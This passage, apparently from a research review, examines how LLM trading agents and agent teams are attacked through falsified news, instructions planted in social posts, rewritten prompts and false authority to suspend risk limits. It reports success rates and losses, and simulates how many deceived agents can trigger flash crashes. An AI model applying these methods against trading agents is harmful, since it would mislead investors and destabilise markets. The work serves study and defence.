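| False articles, a tenth of the feed | News analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% | +$4 |
| Instructions planted in posts | Social media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% | −$30 |
| Prompt rewritten to argue one side | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% | −$60 |
| Prompt rewritten to reverse the analysis | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% | +$40 |
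| False authority to suspend risk limits | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% | −$43 |

The attack on the risk manager succeeded nearly every time because that role makes the final decision, and no later member can correct it. Na and colleagues do not conclude that risk managers are the easiest members to deceive, since this attacker also had more access than someone who can only publish articles. In a team where the agent that enforces the risk limits also makes the final decision, one compromised prompt disables both functions.

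The median successful attack on the risk manager changed the account by $0, although the average loss of $43 per attempt means that some attacks did cost money. The simulated account is either fully invested or fully in cash, so a false "buy" does nothing if the account already holds the stock, and a false "sell" does nothing if it holds cash. The reversed trader made money on average because of a few large gains, but the median successful attack on it cost $85. A test should report both the success rate and the loss, because a high success rate does not imply a large loss.

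Na and colleagues reran their GPT-4.1 experiments three times on 50 of the 305 decisions. Although they set the temperature to 0, the success rates of attacks on individual roles had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points between runs. Wang and Saxena found no changes in 150 clean reruns of their agent, but that agent makes one model call per decision, while the team Na and colleagues tested makes about ten, and the choice of which articles to falsify also varied. Variation between runs could easily explain the difference between 21.8% and 18.0%, but not the much larger one between 98.9% and 53.3%.

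A smaller team of three analysts let Na and colleagues compare ways of combining opinions. These are the success rates when GPT-4.1 agents read a feed in which a tenth of the articles were false:

| How the team decides | Target sell | Target buy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the analysts | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's, then one agent decides | 1.7% | 14.2% |
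| Reports pass along a chain | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One agent reads all three reports and decides | 5.6% | 23.6% |

Voting was the best protection against a false "sell" and the worst against a false "buy". On 44.6% of the days when a false "buy" could have succeeded, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so one misled analyst was enough to make a majority. Honest analysts almost never favoured selling, so one misled analyst stayed in the minority. When the attacker misled two of the three analysts, the success rate of a false "buy" rose to 68.7%. The safety ranking of the four structures changed again with the Chinese model Qwen3, so designers can't pick the safest structure from a list and would need to know how often the agents agree when they aren't under attack.

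Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, tracked how false information spread through a similar team by measuring the agents' numerical forecasts. They replayed Apple's share price from 1 November to 1 December 2021 and falsified between 15% and 75% of the social media posts that the team read. They defined belief shift as the average forecast under attack minus the average in the clean run. With persistently negative posts, the social media analyst's forecast shifted by −0.78 when 15% of the posts were false and by −1.41 at 75%. The forecast of the coordinator, which also received reports from a news analyst and a fundamentals analyst, shifted by −0.41 and −0.59. The other analysts' reports therefore offset about half of the effect at 15% and somewhat more at 75%.

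The team's return fell by 0.6 points at the lowest dose and 4.4 points at the highest, averaged over five runs. A single agent with the same information lost between 5.2 and 6.2 points, and a team with two coordinators lost at most 2.4. Na and colleagues also found a single agent easier to steer than any of their four teams. Wang and Saxena found the same for most of their team arrangements, but their debating team did no better than a single agent. The evidence is fairly consistent that a well-designed team reduces the effect of false signals, but the studies differ on which design is best.

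Sua and colleagues argue that more stocks and more months would tighten their estimates without changing how a signal spreads. That seems reasonable for the forecasts, but it isn't for the losses. Apple's shares rose by about a tenth in that month, so the negative posts cost money by steering the team away from a rising stock. In a month when Apple fell, the same posts would probably have saved money. When the false posts were randomly positive or negative, the return rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

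A Sharpe ratio calculated over one month can be very unstable. In the tests by Sua and colleagues, a dose of 15% lowered the return of the team with two coordinators by 0.3 points but raised its annualised Sharpe ratio by 3.2. The researchers accept that the ratio is sensitive to short periods, and they check it against the changes in return and volatility.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

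The 62% that Wang and Saxena found for false news, the 26.67% for AutoRedTrader and the 21.8% for Na and colleagues' false articles count different things, so the first attack is not necessarily the strongest.

Suppose an attacker wants an agent to sell. Over 100 days, the clean agent buys on 40, holds on 34 and sells on 26. Under attack, 20 of the buys and holds become sales and another 10 buys become holds. On 15 more days the agent still buys, but a different number of shares. Liu and colleagues would count the 30 changed decisions, for a rate of 30%. Na and colleagues would count only the 20 new sales and divide by the 74 days on which the clean agent wasn't selling, which gives 27%. Wang and Saxena would also count the 15 changes in quantity, which gives 45%. If the clean agent had already been selling on 60 days, the same 20 new sales would give 50% by Na and colleagues' definition.

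The attackers also have different powers. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, study headlines with content that human readers can't see but a language model still reads. The model only judges the sentiment of the news, and an algorithmic trading system uses that judgement to decide what to buy or sell. According to Na and colleagues, the altered headlines led to measurable losses. A human editor would see nothing to correct in such a headline, but could catch a false earnings report by checking it. Wang and Saxena say the closest studies differ in the attacker's point of entry, the form of the false content, the factors the researchers varied and the system under attack.

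| Study | What the attacker controls | System and period | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | News, tool replies, instructions or records, one at a time | Two single agents, about 100 stocks, one month | Return and risk |
| Liu and colleagues | News every day, plus part of the agent's prompt | One agent with memory, Bitcoin, 60 days | Share of all decisions that changed |
| Na and colleagues | A tenth of articles or posts, or one agent's prompt or input | Teams, five assets, 61 trading days | Share of eligible decisions that moved to the target |
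| Sua and colleagues | 15–75% of the posts the system reads | Teams and a single agent, Apple shares, one month | Shift in forecasts and returns |

Ranking the attacks would require testing several of them on the same agent, over the same days, with the same access and one definition of success. Liu and colleagues come closest by comparing AutoRedTrader with three rival methods, but only AutoRedTrader was designed for financial news, and the test covered one asset over one period. Such comparisons are useful within a single study, but figures from different studies show little more than that each attack worked on the system its designers chose.

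### Agents that look robust because they barely react

An agent that hardly trades will pass most of these tests. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) encountered this problem when replaying cryptocurrency prices in four versions. One version left the prices unchanged. Another added random noise with a standard deviation of 2% and occasional jumps in trading volume to three times the normal level. A third combined noise with altered trends and false breakouts, in which a price appears to leave its usual range. The adversarial version contained false signals aimed at popular technical indicators.

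Yuan and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 100. Total return made up 35% of the score, the Sharpe ratio 30%, the share of winning trades 20% and a penalty for drawdown 15%. Some of the results were:

| Model | Unaltered prices | Noise | False breakouts | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
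| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 33.5 |

In the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Yuan and colleagues report that seven of 12 models scored about 33 whatever happened to the prices. Another version of the abstract gives the figure as eight of 13, apparently because it includes a second run of Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models with flat scores followed a fixed strategy, probably buying once and holding or scarcely trading at all. A bank that chose its trading agent by how little the score changes under attack could therefore end up with one of these models, such as Qwen3-8B.

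Gemma3-27B had the highest overall crypto score even though it lost 28 points when the prices became noisy, the largest fall of any model. The overall score gives the unaltered prices a weight of 40%, so a very good result on those prices made up for the loss.

This test also lacks the main advantage of the other replays, a shared price path. Yuan and colleagues altered the prices themselves, and if they also calculated profits from the altered prices, a score could change without any change in the agent's behaviour. That might be why GPT-4o did better on the adversarial version than on the unaltered one, but it could also be chance, since each model ran only once.

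Inactivity also makes the teams' results harder to interpret. Na and colleagues' voting team chose to hold on 293 of 305 clean days, which helps explain why it so rarely sold by mistake. Yan and colleagues' fixed-pipeline agent kept only about a fifth of its money in the market, which left little for false news to affect.

Yuan and colleagues infer inactivity from the flat scores, but a tester could check it by counting trades and measuring the share of money invested in the clean run. The tester could also compare the model with two simple programs, one that never trades and one that buys on the first day and holds. If the model's scores match either program's on all four versions of the prices, its robustness does not come from recognising manipulation.

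## Evidence that historical tests mislead

In a historical replay, testers show an agent only the prices and news available on each date, but they can't control what its model learned in training. If the replay has reached March 2022 and the model's training data runs to 2023, that data may show how the month ended. This look-ahead contamination can make an agent seem better at trading, or harder to fool, than it is.

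Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, describe it as a mismatch between two models. Let F(q; θ) be the answer that a model with parameters θ gives to a question q. A tester who replays date t wants the first of these answers but gets the second:

F(q; θ from training on text up to date t)

F(q; θ from training on all text up to the model's cutoff)

A model can draw on knowledge of later events even when the prompt contains none. Asked to judge the tone of a 2007 article on housing, it may call the article negative because its training data covers the crash of 2008, while a reader in 2007 would have called it optimistic. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that it is impossible to tell from a model's answers alone how it produced them. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may be a real mistake or an imitation of what people believed at the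 time.

### What models remember

Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, only the names and dates of economic figures and asked for their values. For dates from 1990 to September 2023, its average error was 0.03 percentage points on the unemployment rate and 0.15 on economic growth. For dates after the cutoff, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95. It also reproduced share prices, more accurately for well-known companies and recent dates.

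Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. The models averaged 85% on prices, where an answer within 1% got full marks, and 93% on how shares had reacted to particular events. The second result is more worrying for tests that include news, because a trading agent has to predict roughly the same thing, how an event will affect a share price.

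Researchers deliberately contaminated two small open models by training them on data about the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from 2020 to 2022. On data from the first half of 2022, one model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%. On data that neither model had seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth. A tester who used only the 2022 data would have concluded that the training had taught the models to forecast.

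### A famous hoax can make an agent look safer

Most of this research concerns profits, but FARSIGHT provides the clearest example for vulnerability testing. Wang and Saxena replayed the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which held 300 shares of a large company. Gemini sold in 28% of 162 decisions when they used the tweet word for word, including Barack Obama's name, and in 96% when they replaced the name with "the President".

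In 98 of the 116 replies in which Gemini didn't sell on the original tweet, it named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Wang and Saxena conclude that it appears to remember the event instead of judging the claim. Gemini may also have sometimes rejected the tweet as out of date, since Obama left office in 2017. Either way, the original tweet gives the model a reason for doubt that a new hoax wouldn't, so a bank that tested only with the original would greatly underestimate the risk.

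Testers therefore need newly written hoaxes. They also need to keep replacing them, because later models may train on the published ones.

### Returns before and after the cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues tested five published agent designs, all running on GPT-4o, on shares from the NASDAQ-100. They compared the agents' results from April to September 2021, which GPT-4o's training data covers, with those from July to December 2024, which it doesn't. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

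These drops are large, but *Profit Mirage* overstates them by calling the later returns a "statistical zero", because an agent whose return halves is still making money. Three of the older designs also earned more than buying and holding on all six assets in the paper's own test from July 2024 to June 2025, despite its claim that almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff.

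*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) makes a similar comparison with five large technology stocks and a popular open-source agent, AI Hedge Fund. It includes commercial models called Pitinf, which their developer designed to know nothing after January 2020, and several simple strategies that use no language model. The table shows each strategy's return minus the buy-and-hold return, in percentage points. Buying and holding earned about 25% in both periods.

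| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Benhenda attributes the fall in the standard models' results to look-ahead contamination. But random trading, which has no memory, also lost ten points against buying and holding. The two periods evidently differed despite their similar overall returns, so memory may explain only part of the fall. The contrast with Pitinf is better evidence of contamination, though outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Each result also rests on only six monthly decisions.

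Models do not always do well in replays of the years before their cutoff, despite how much they have memorized about those years. Li, Kim and colleagues (*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, 2025) built a test framework called FINSABER and ran two of the same designs, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. With companies picked at random from the S&P 500, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem.

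A likely explanation is that models have memorized more about famous stocks and recent years, while FINSABER's random picks covered 91 companies over two decades. If so, contamination would be worst in short, recent tests on a few famous companies. Li, Kim and colleagues report that the original evaluation of FinMem covered five stocks for six months, and that the evaluation of TradingAgents, another popular design, covered three stocks for three months.

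### Ways to keep the future out

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a given date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore information from after 2010 and asked whether economic growth would exceed 2.5% in each quarter. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those afterwards. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, probably just two quarters out of five.

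**Dates after the cutoff.** *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, argues that economists can manage contamination through careful choice of model and research design. The obvious way to do this is to test a model only on events after its training data ends. In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 and other models this way, using data from March to June 2025. Such a window goes out of date, since the training data for models trained in 2026 probably covers those months, and Chen and colleagues plan to keep updating the window. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) went further and tested agents in live markets for 50 days.

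The period after the cutoff is often too short to establish skill. Suppose an agent correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall on 55% of days. For an 80% chance of distinguishing this from coin-tossing at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 784 days

Showing that an agent is profitable would take more than three years of trading, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model. Showing that an attack works takes much less data. If an attack changes 20% of decisions and clean reruns change 2%, about 45 independent decisions in each condition are enough. Testers also have to restrict the agent's search tools, or the agent may find an article published after the replayed date.

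**Masked names.** Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls. GPT-4o still named the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, and gave the correct quarter and year for 93% of Apple's. It recognised the furniture company Ethan Allen from a statement that still mentioned design centres and wholesale backlogs. Testers could remove those clues too, but an agent needs some of them to judge the news.

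Masking can even improve forecasts. Glasserman and Lin, whose study Lopez-Lira and colleagues summarise, found that within the training period, forecasts from anonymised headlines beat those from the originals. They suggest that a company's name distracts the model by bringing in general knowledge about the company. A difference between masked and unmasked results therefore doesn't measure memory alone.

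**Altered histories.** Li, Zeng and colleagues chose 30 important moments for each of ten stocks and altered the agents' inputs by removing or rewriting events, replacing prices with averages or random paths, and changing technical indicators. The agents kept 69% to 82% of their predictions, which the researchers take as evidence that the agents were reciting memorised patterns. But an agent that nearly always answers "hold", like the inactive models in *TraderBench*, would also keep most of its predictions. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would help to separate the two explanations, because memory can't explain why an agent ignores changes to events it has never read about.

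Li, Zeng and colleagues' own system, FactFin, has the model write trading rules as code and favours rules whose decisions change when the history changes. Only 24% to 34% of its predictions stayed the same when the history was altered. However, FactFin selects its rules partly by this measure, so a low figure is expected, and a rule that reacted to noise would also score well. Altered histories can also contradict themselves, for example by pairing news of record profits with a random fall in the price.

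**Models trained only up to a date** come closest to giving testers the answer they want. But a bank that tests its agent with Pitinf will deploy it with another model, and vulnerability varies widely between models. When Wang and Saxena replayed a fake tweet about the drug maker Eli Lilly, for example, Gemini sold in 97% of decisions and GPT-5.6 Luna in none. A replay with a substitute model can help show whether a strategy makes money, but it provides little evidence about whether the deployed agent will believe a hoax.

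Other researchers try to detect contamination instead of preventing it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) examines the limits of filtering out memorised trading signals with membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that any such test gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised, because a model that fails to recall a fact when asked one question may recall it when asked another.

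### Trading costs

A replay that leaves out fees and slippage overstates the profit of an agent that trades often. Suppose an agent buys 100 shares at about $50, sells them a few days later, and does this 40 times in three months. It makes $10 each time at the recorded prices, or $400 in total. Li, Kim and colleagues used a commission of $0.0049 a share with a minimum of $0.99 per order, so each of the 80 orders costs $0.99. The result then depends on slippage:

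| | Slippage of 1 cent a share | Slippage of 5 cents a share |
|---|---|---|
| Profit at recorded prices | $400 | $400 |
| Commission on 80 orders | −$79 | −$79 |
| Slippage on 80 orders | −$80 | −$400 |
| Result | $241 | −$79 |

With the higher slippage, the agent earns $10 from each purchase and sale but pays $11.98 in costs, so it loses more money the more it trades. Many American brokers charge no commission, but their customers still pay slippage.

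Published designs differ widely in how much they trade. In the FINSABER tests, FinMem spent five to nine times as large a share on commissions as FinAgent, and Li, Kim and colleagues blame overtrading for FinMem's persistent losses. StockBench, by contrast, deducts no fees when it converts each order into shares at the day's opening price.

### Favourable months and stocks

Li, Kim and colleagues also repeated FinMem's original test, which covered October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a return of 62% on Tesla, but the repeat returned 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both versions still did much better than holding Tesla's shares, which fell by 20%, but on Microsoft they did worse than buying and holding.

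When the test was extended to two decades, the agents earned more than buying and holding Tesla stock but less than buying and holding Netflix. This comparison still used companies that researchers knew had succeeded. An investor in 2004 couldn't have known to choose Netflix and Amazon, and a list of today's large companies leaves out those that went bankrupt. FINSABER's broader test therefore used the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market.

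The choice of stocks affects results even within a single period. In StockBench, Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% with five stocks, gained 3.2% with ten, gained 1.9% with 20 and lost 0.5% with 30. The benchmark's main test used 20 stocks. The abstract reports that most models struggle to beat buying and holding, while the results section reports that most of them do beat it. Eight of the 13 models did, returning 1.1% to 2.5% compared with 0.4% for buying and holding. But Kimi-K2's return had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points between runs, so much of the ranking could be due to chance.

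### Which errors cancel in a paired test

Vulnerability tests compare a clean run with an attacked run on the same history, which removes some of these errors. Let T be the return an agent would earn in an accurate test and b the error that the replay adds. The measured effect of an attack is:

(T attacked − T clean) + (b attacked − b clean)

An error cancels only if it is the same in both runs. A fixed monthly data fee cancels completely, but a general rise in the market cancels only to the extent that both accounts stay invested.

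When an attack changes how often an agent trades, leaving out trading costs distorts the comparison between the clean and attacked runs. In TradeTrap, rewritten instructions raised the number of trades from 47 to 391 on a $5,000 account. At $0.99 a trade, fees would take 0.9% of the clean account and 7.7% of the attacked one. The gap between their returns would then grow from about 7 percentage points to almost 14, assuming the fees didn't change either agent's trades.

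The choice of stocks doesn't cancel either. If testers choose companies that they know did well, any attack that causes sales looks expensive.

Memory can make a test understate or overstate the danger of an attack. The test understates it if an agent ignores a false report because it remembers how the share price moved next. For the opposite case, suppose an agent earns 20% without an attack, with 15 of those points coming from memory, and earns 2% when false news leads it to abandon what it remembers. The attack appears to reduce its return by 18 points, although an agent without that memory would have fallen only from 5% to 2%.

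Leaving price impact out of both the clean and attacked runs can still distort the comparison between them. A clean agent that sells a few shares a day would barely move the price, while an attacked agent that sold its whole position in a thinly traded stock could push down the price it receives.

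## Simulated markets in which orders move the price

In a historical replay, the next price is the same whether an agent sells 100 shares or 100,000. A tester can learn that a false report makes the agent sell, but not how far the sale would push the price down, whether other agents would sell too, or what the owner would receive for the shares. To study those effects, researchers build artificial markets in which each order changes the order book and other simulated traders react.

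The results depend heavily on the simulated traders, because almost any attack will crash a market with too few buyers and none will crash one with enough patient buyers. Researchers therefore need evidence that the simulated traders respond to orders roughly as real ones would, which is harder to get than making the simulation produce realistic-looking prices.

### How an order-book simulator works

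Byrd and Hybinette (2019), in *ABIDES*, introduced a simulator in which tens of thousands of traders exchange messages with one simulated exchange. They modelled the messages on those that the Nasdaq exchange uses. A typical trade has four steps:

1. A trader asks the exchange for current prices and waits for the reply.
2. The trader takes some time to decide, then sends an order.
3. The order reaches the exchange after another delay, and the exchange matches it with the best orders in the book.
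4. Any unfilled part of a priced order stays in the book, where other traders can react to it.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) describes how ABIDES simulates network delays and the time a trader spends computing. Computing time matters for LLM agents because they are slow. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents at more than 240 seconds per decision, so its orders are based on prices more than four minutes old.

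The simulated traders also need reasons to trade. In ABIDES, a tester can set a path for the share's fundamental value, or what the share is really worth. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) uses a path that drifts around a long-run average and occasionally jumps. Value traders observe this path and typically buy when the price is below it and sell when the price is above it. Other traders follow simpler rules or use recent orders to estimate how likely a new order is to be filled.

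A tester can instead replay the real orders from a past day and add an agent. But the recorded orders arrive as they did that day, even if the agent has just halved the price. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) takes an intermediate approach. It uses a neural network inside ABIDES to supply the background orders, and rule-based traders interact with the network.

### Markets learned from recorded orders

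Other researchers train a neural network to generate the whole stream of orders. The network predicts the next order from recent ones, much as a language model predicts the next word, and a matching engine executes that order before the network predicts another. To test an agent, the researcher inserts the agent's orders into the stream and lets the network continue from there.

*MarketGPT* (Wheeler and Varner, 2024) presents an early learned market simulator. *TradeFM* (2026) uses a model trained on billions of transactions in American shares. The model receives only the events visible to a single market participant, not the full order book. *M3* (2026) uses a model that represents both the orders and the state of the book, and applies it to test liquidity under stress and estimate how a large order would move the price. MarS is another learned simulator.

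With rule-based traders, a tester knows why each one bought or sold and can change a single assumption, such as the number of value traders. But hand-written rules may leave out much of what real traders do. A learned generator captures patterns nobody wrote down, but it is much harder to find out why it generated more selling after a large sale.

### How researchers check realism

Researchers first compare the simulated prices with known regularities of real ones. For example, volatility clusters, so days of large price moves tend to follow one another. *Controllable Financial Market Generation with Diffusion Guided Meta Agent* (2024) traces this kind of check back to the early rule-based simulations. Wheeler and Varner report passing it, as does *TradeFM*.

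*LOB-Bench* (2025) measures how much generated orders differ from real ones in the gap between the best bid and offer, the volumes waiting in the book, the balance between buyers and sellers, and the time between messages. It also includes a network trained to tell real data from generated data, and checks how the price responds to single events. Models that predict one message at a time did better than older types of model.

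None of this tests the response to a large order. Institutions usually split such an order into many small ones, and studies of real markets have found that the total price impact grows roughly with the square root of the order's size. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, write the rule as:

I(Q) = σ × Y × (Q / V)^β, with β ≈ 0.5

Here I is the expected price change, σ the share's daily volatility, Q the size of the order and V the day's trading volume. Y is a constant, about 0.5 in real markets. If a share has a daily volatility of 2% and someone buys 1% of the day's volume, the expected impact is 2% × 0.5 × √0.01, or 0.1%. An order four times as large has an impact of 0.2%, only twice as much. Once the order is complete, the impact falls to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the period the order took, and to about half after ten times that period.

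Nigmatulin and colleagues inserted orders of this kind, each made of 100 small trades, into the output of five learned generators for five Nasdaq shares. They ran each test with a buy order and a sell order and took half the difference, so that any drift in the generated price cancelled out. They also ran a blind version, in which the simulator filled the orders but the generator never saw them. The impact was at least three times as large when the generator could see the orders, so most of it came from the generator's own response. To measure how the impact faded, they used shorter orders of ten trades. The results for the chip maker AMD were:

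| | Real markets | Five generators |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent β | About 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.93 |
| Size of impact, Y | About 0.5 | 2.2 to 8.6 |
| Impact left after ten execution periods, compared with its peak | About 50% | 88% to 136% |

An order therefore moved the price too far, and large orders were too costly relative to small ones. With an exponent of 0.93, an order four times as large has 3.6 times the impact. In four of the five generators, the price kept moving in the same direction after the order had finished. In the fifth, the impact declined somewhat, but prices also drifted heavily when nobody inserted an order, so the decline may only be drift. A flash crash is a fall that largely reverses, so a tester using these generators could easily mistake a brief dip for a lasting collapse.

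The researchers suspect that the generators use too little of the recent past to bring the price back to its earlier level. Doubling the size of the book or the number of traders wouldn't fix that. Their tests covered one month, one exchange and one trading speed, and the exponent depends on those choices. MarS apparently did better, with a square-root-shaped response, but that experiment didn't separate the generator's reaction from the effect of using up orders in the book.

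### Why matching the past is not enough

A plain historical replay matches past prices and volumes perfectly but doesn't react to orders. A generator can score well on the same statistics and still react wrongly. Nigmatulin and colleagues ranked all their models by a LOB-Bench score and by closeness to the square-root rule. The two rankings tended to agree for Google's shares (correlation +0.54) and disagree for Microsoft's (−0.71).

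Simulating an attack makes a learned generator extrapolate further from its data, because past order records contain few days on which hundreds of LLM agents sold the same share after reading the same invented story. Electronic Arts was the only share in the benchmark that the generators hadn't trained on, and its Y was between 12 and 50, compared with 1.7 to 19 for the others. The errors could well be larger with a new kind of trader than with a new share.

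Researchers who write the traders' rules by hand face the same uncertainty, but they can at least vary each rule and check whether the result still holds. Wang and Saxena took this approach to find out what happens when many LLM agents trade one share.

### How three models traded one position

The first experiment tested the decisions of individual models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market snapshots three times, for 324 calls per model. A snapshot described an account with 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon, either just bought or already down 3%. The share price had changed by between −6% and +6% in five minutes. Half the snapshots included an invented, unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounts.

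The researchers then repeated the exercise with four hoaxes that had moved real markets: the Emulex press release of 2000, the Associated Press tweet of 2013, a fake tweet about Eli Lilly in 2022, and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. The table shows how often each model sold.

| False report | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
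| Emulex press release, with another company's name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, with Obama's name removed | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the invented investigation, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna's caution depends on the story. It sold every time on the Emulex release but looks cautious on the Associated Press and Pentagon reports, and in 307 of 324 replies it wrote that the item needed confirmation. A model may also recognise a famous hoax, as the earlier comparison of the tweet with and without Obama's name suggested. Checking the source's label would probably not have helped, because the real hoaxes came from a news wire, a hacked news account and fake accounts with verification badges.

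Without any news, the three models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just opened the position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money. These differences mattered a great deal in the simulated market, and a test that used only false news would have missed them.

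Reports that the chief executive had resigned or that the company had cut its profit forecast had much the same effect. After either report, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. A longer prompt that imitated a team of analysts and a risk manager didn't prevent the sales.

### A one-share market, worked by hand

Wang and Saxena then let up to 800 agents trade in a market with a single share, for one simulated hour in steps of one second. The share is always worth $100. Two rules set its price:

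price change in a second = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

value traders' purchases per second = 80 × ($100 − price)

The value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is too low, and sell at the same rate when it is too high. The factor λ, the price impact of one share, starts at $0.0004 and rises up to fivefold when the price has been volatile, to imitate how buyers and sellers withdrew during the Flash Crash of 2010.

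If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price falls until the value traders buy 200 a second, which happens when it is 200 / 80 = $2.50 too low. In the experiment, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, lowered the price by 2.6%. The small difference is probably noise, since the researchers recorded the lowest price of the hour.

λ doesn't appear in that calculation. It affects how fast the price reaches the balance, and how far a sudden burst of orders can push the price beyond it. This explains why the market copes with a steady seller but not with a crowd of agents.

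Four hundred agents with 300 shares each also hold 120,000 shares. But each agent decides once every 240 seconds, the time the researchers had measured for TradingAgents, so the sell orders after a false headline all arrive within about four minutes. The headline reaches 14 out of every 15 agents, so they sell roughly 467 shares a second, and the price balances about $5.80 below the true value. The average deepest fall in the experiment was 9.6%.

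Thinning liquidity can account for much of the gap. A sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by 60 cents when λ is five times as high. Agents don't sell at even intervals, and when several orders arrive within a few seconds, the price drops well below the balance before the value traders can bring it back. The sensitivity tests fit this explanation because, without thinning, 200 agents no longer caused a crash after the headline, although the steady selling program still lowered the price by 2.6%.

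### What happened when the agents traded

The researchers ran each setting with 50 random seeds. A seed fixes the noise and the timing of the shock, so they could compare a market with and without agents, or with and without a safeguard, under the same random conditions. They counted a price fall to at least 5% below the true value as a flash crash.

The false headline alone moved the price by 0.1%. With agents that traded as DeepSeek had, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever of the three models the agents followed. In one run with 400 agents, nothing happened for four minutes, then the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The 400 owners lost 5.2% of their holdings on average. Anyone who had bet on a fall beforehand would have made money without breaking into any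 of the agents.

Old hoaxes also caused crashes. After the fake Emulex press release, 200 agents of any model caused a flash crash in 92% of runs. After the fake Associated Press tweet, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents crashed the market in every run, while Luna agents held their shares and the tweet had no effect.

The agents could also cause a crash without false news. When the selling program lowered the price by 2.6%, DeepSeek's agents began to lose money and sold as well. Their selling turned the dip into a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300. Gemini's agents did some buying at first, but 800 of them still caused a crash in 92% of runs. Luna's agents ignored prices and changed nothing.

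The researchers modelled the last scenario on the crash of 6 May 2010, when high-frequency traders passed contracts from a large selling program back and forth. Prices fell about 9%, and American shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes before they recovered. In the simulation, a program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes produces a similar fall of 9.2%, which matches the hand calculation (733 shares a second divided by 80 is $9.17). With 400 DeepSeek agents the fall was 17.3%, and with 800 it was 23.7%. Each agent had a plausible reason to sell, but its owner would have done better by holding.

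### Halts that helped and stop-losses that didn't

The experiment included three safeguards, all of which work without waiting for the language model. An order freeze stops new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A loss limit caps each agent's position at 300 shares and halts the agent once it has lost 3%. A second-source rule prevents an agent from acting on a headline until another source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

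| Safeguards | False headline | Selling program | 2010-style crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
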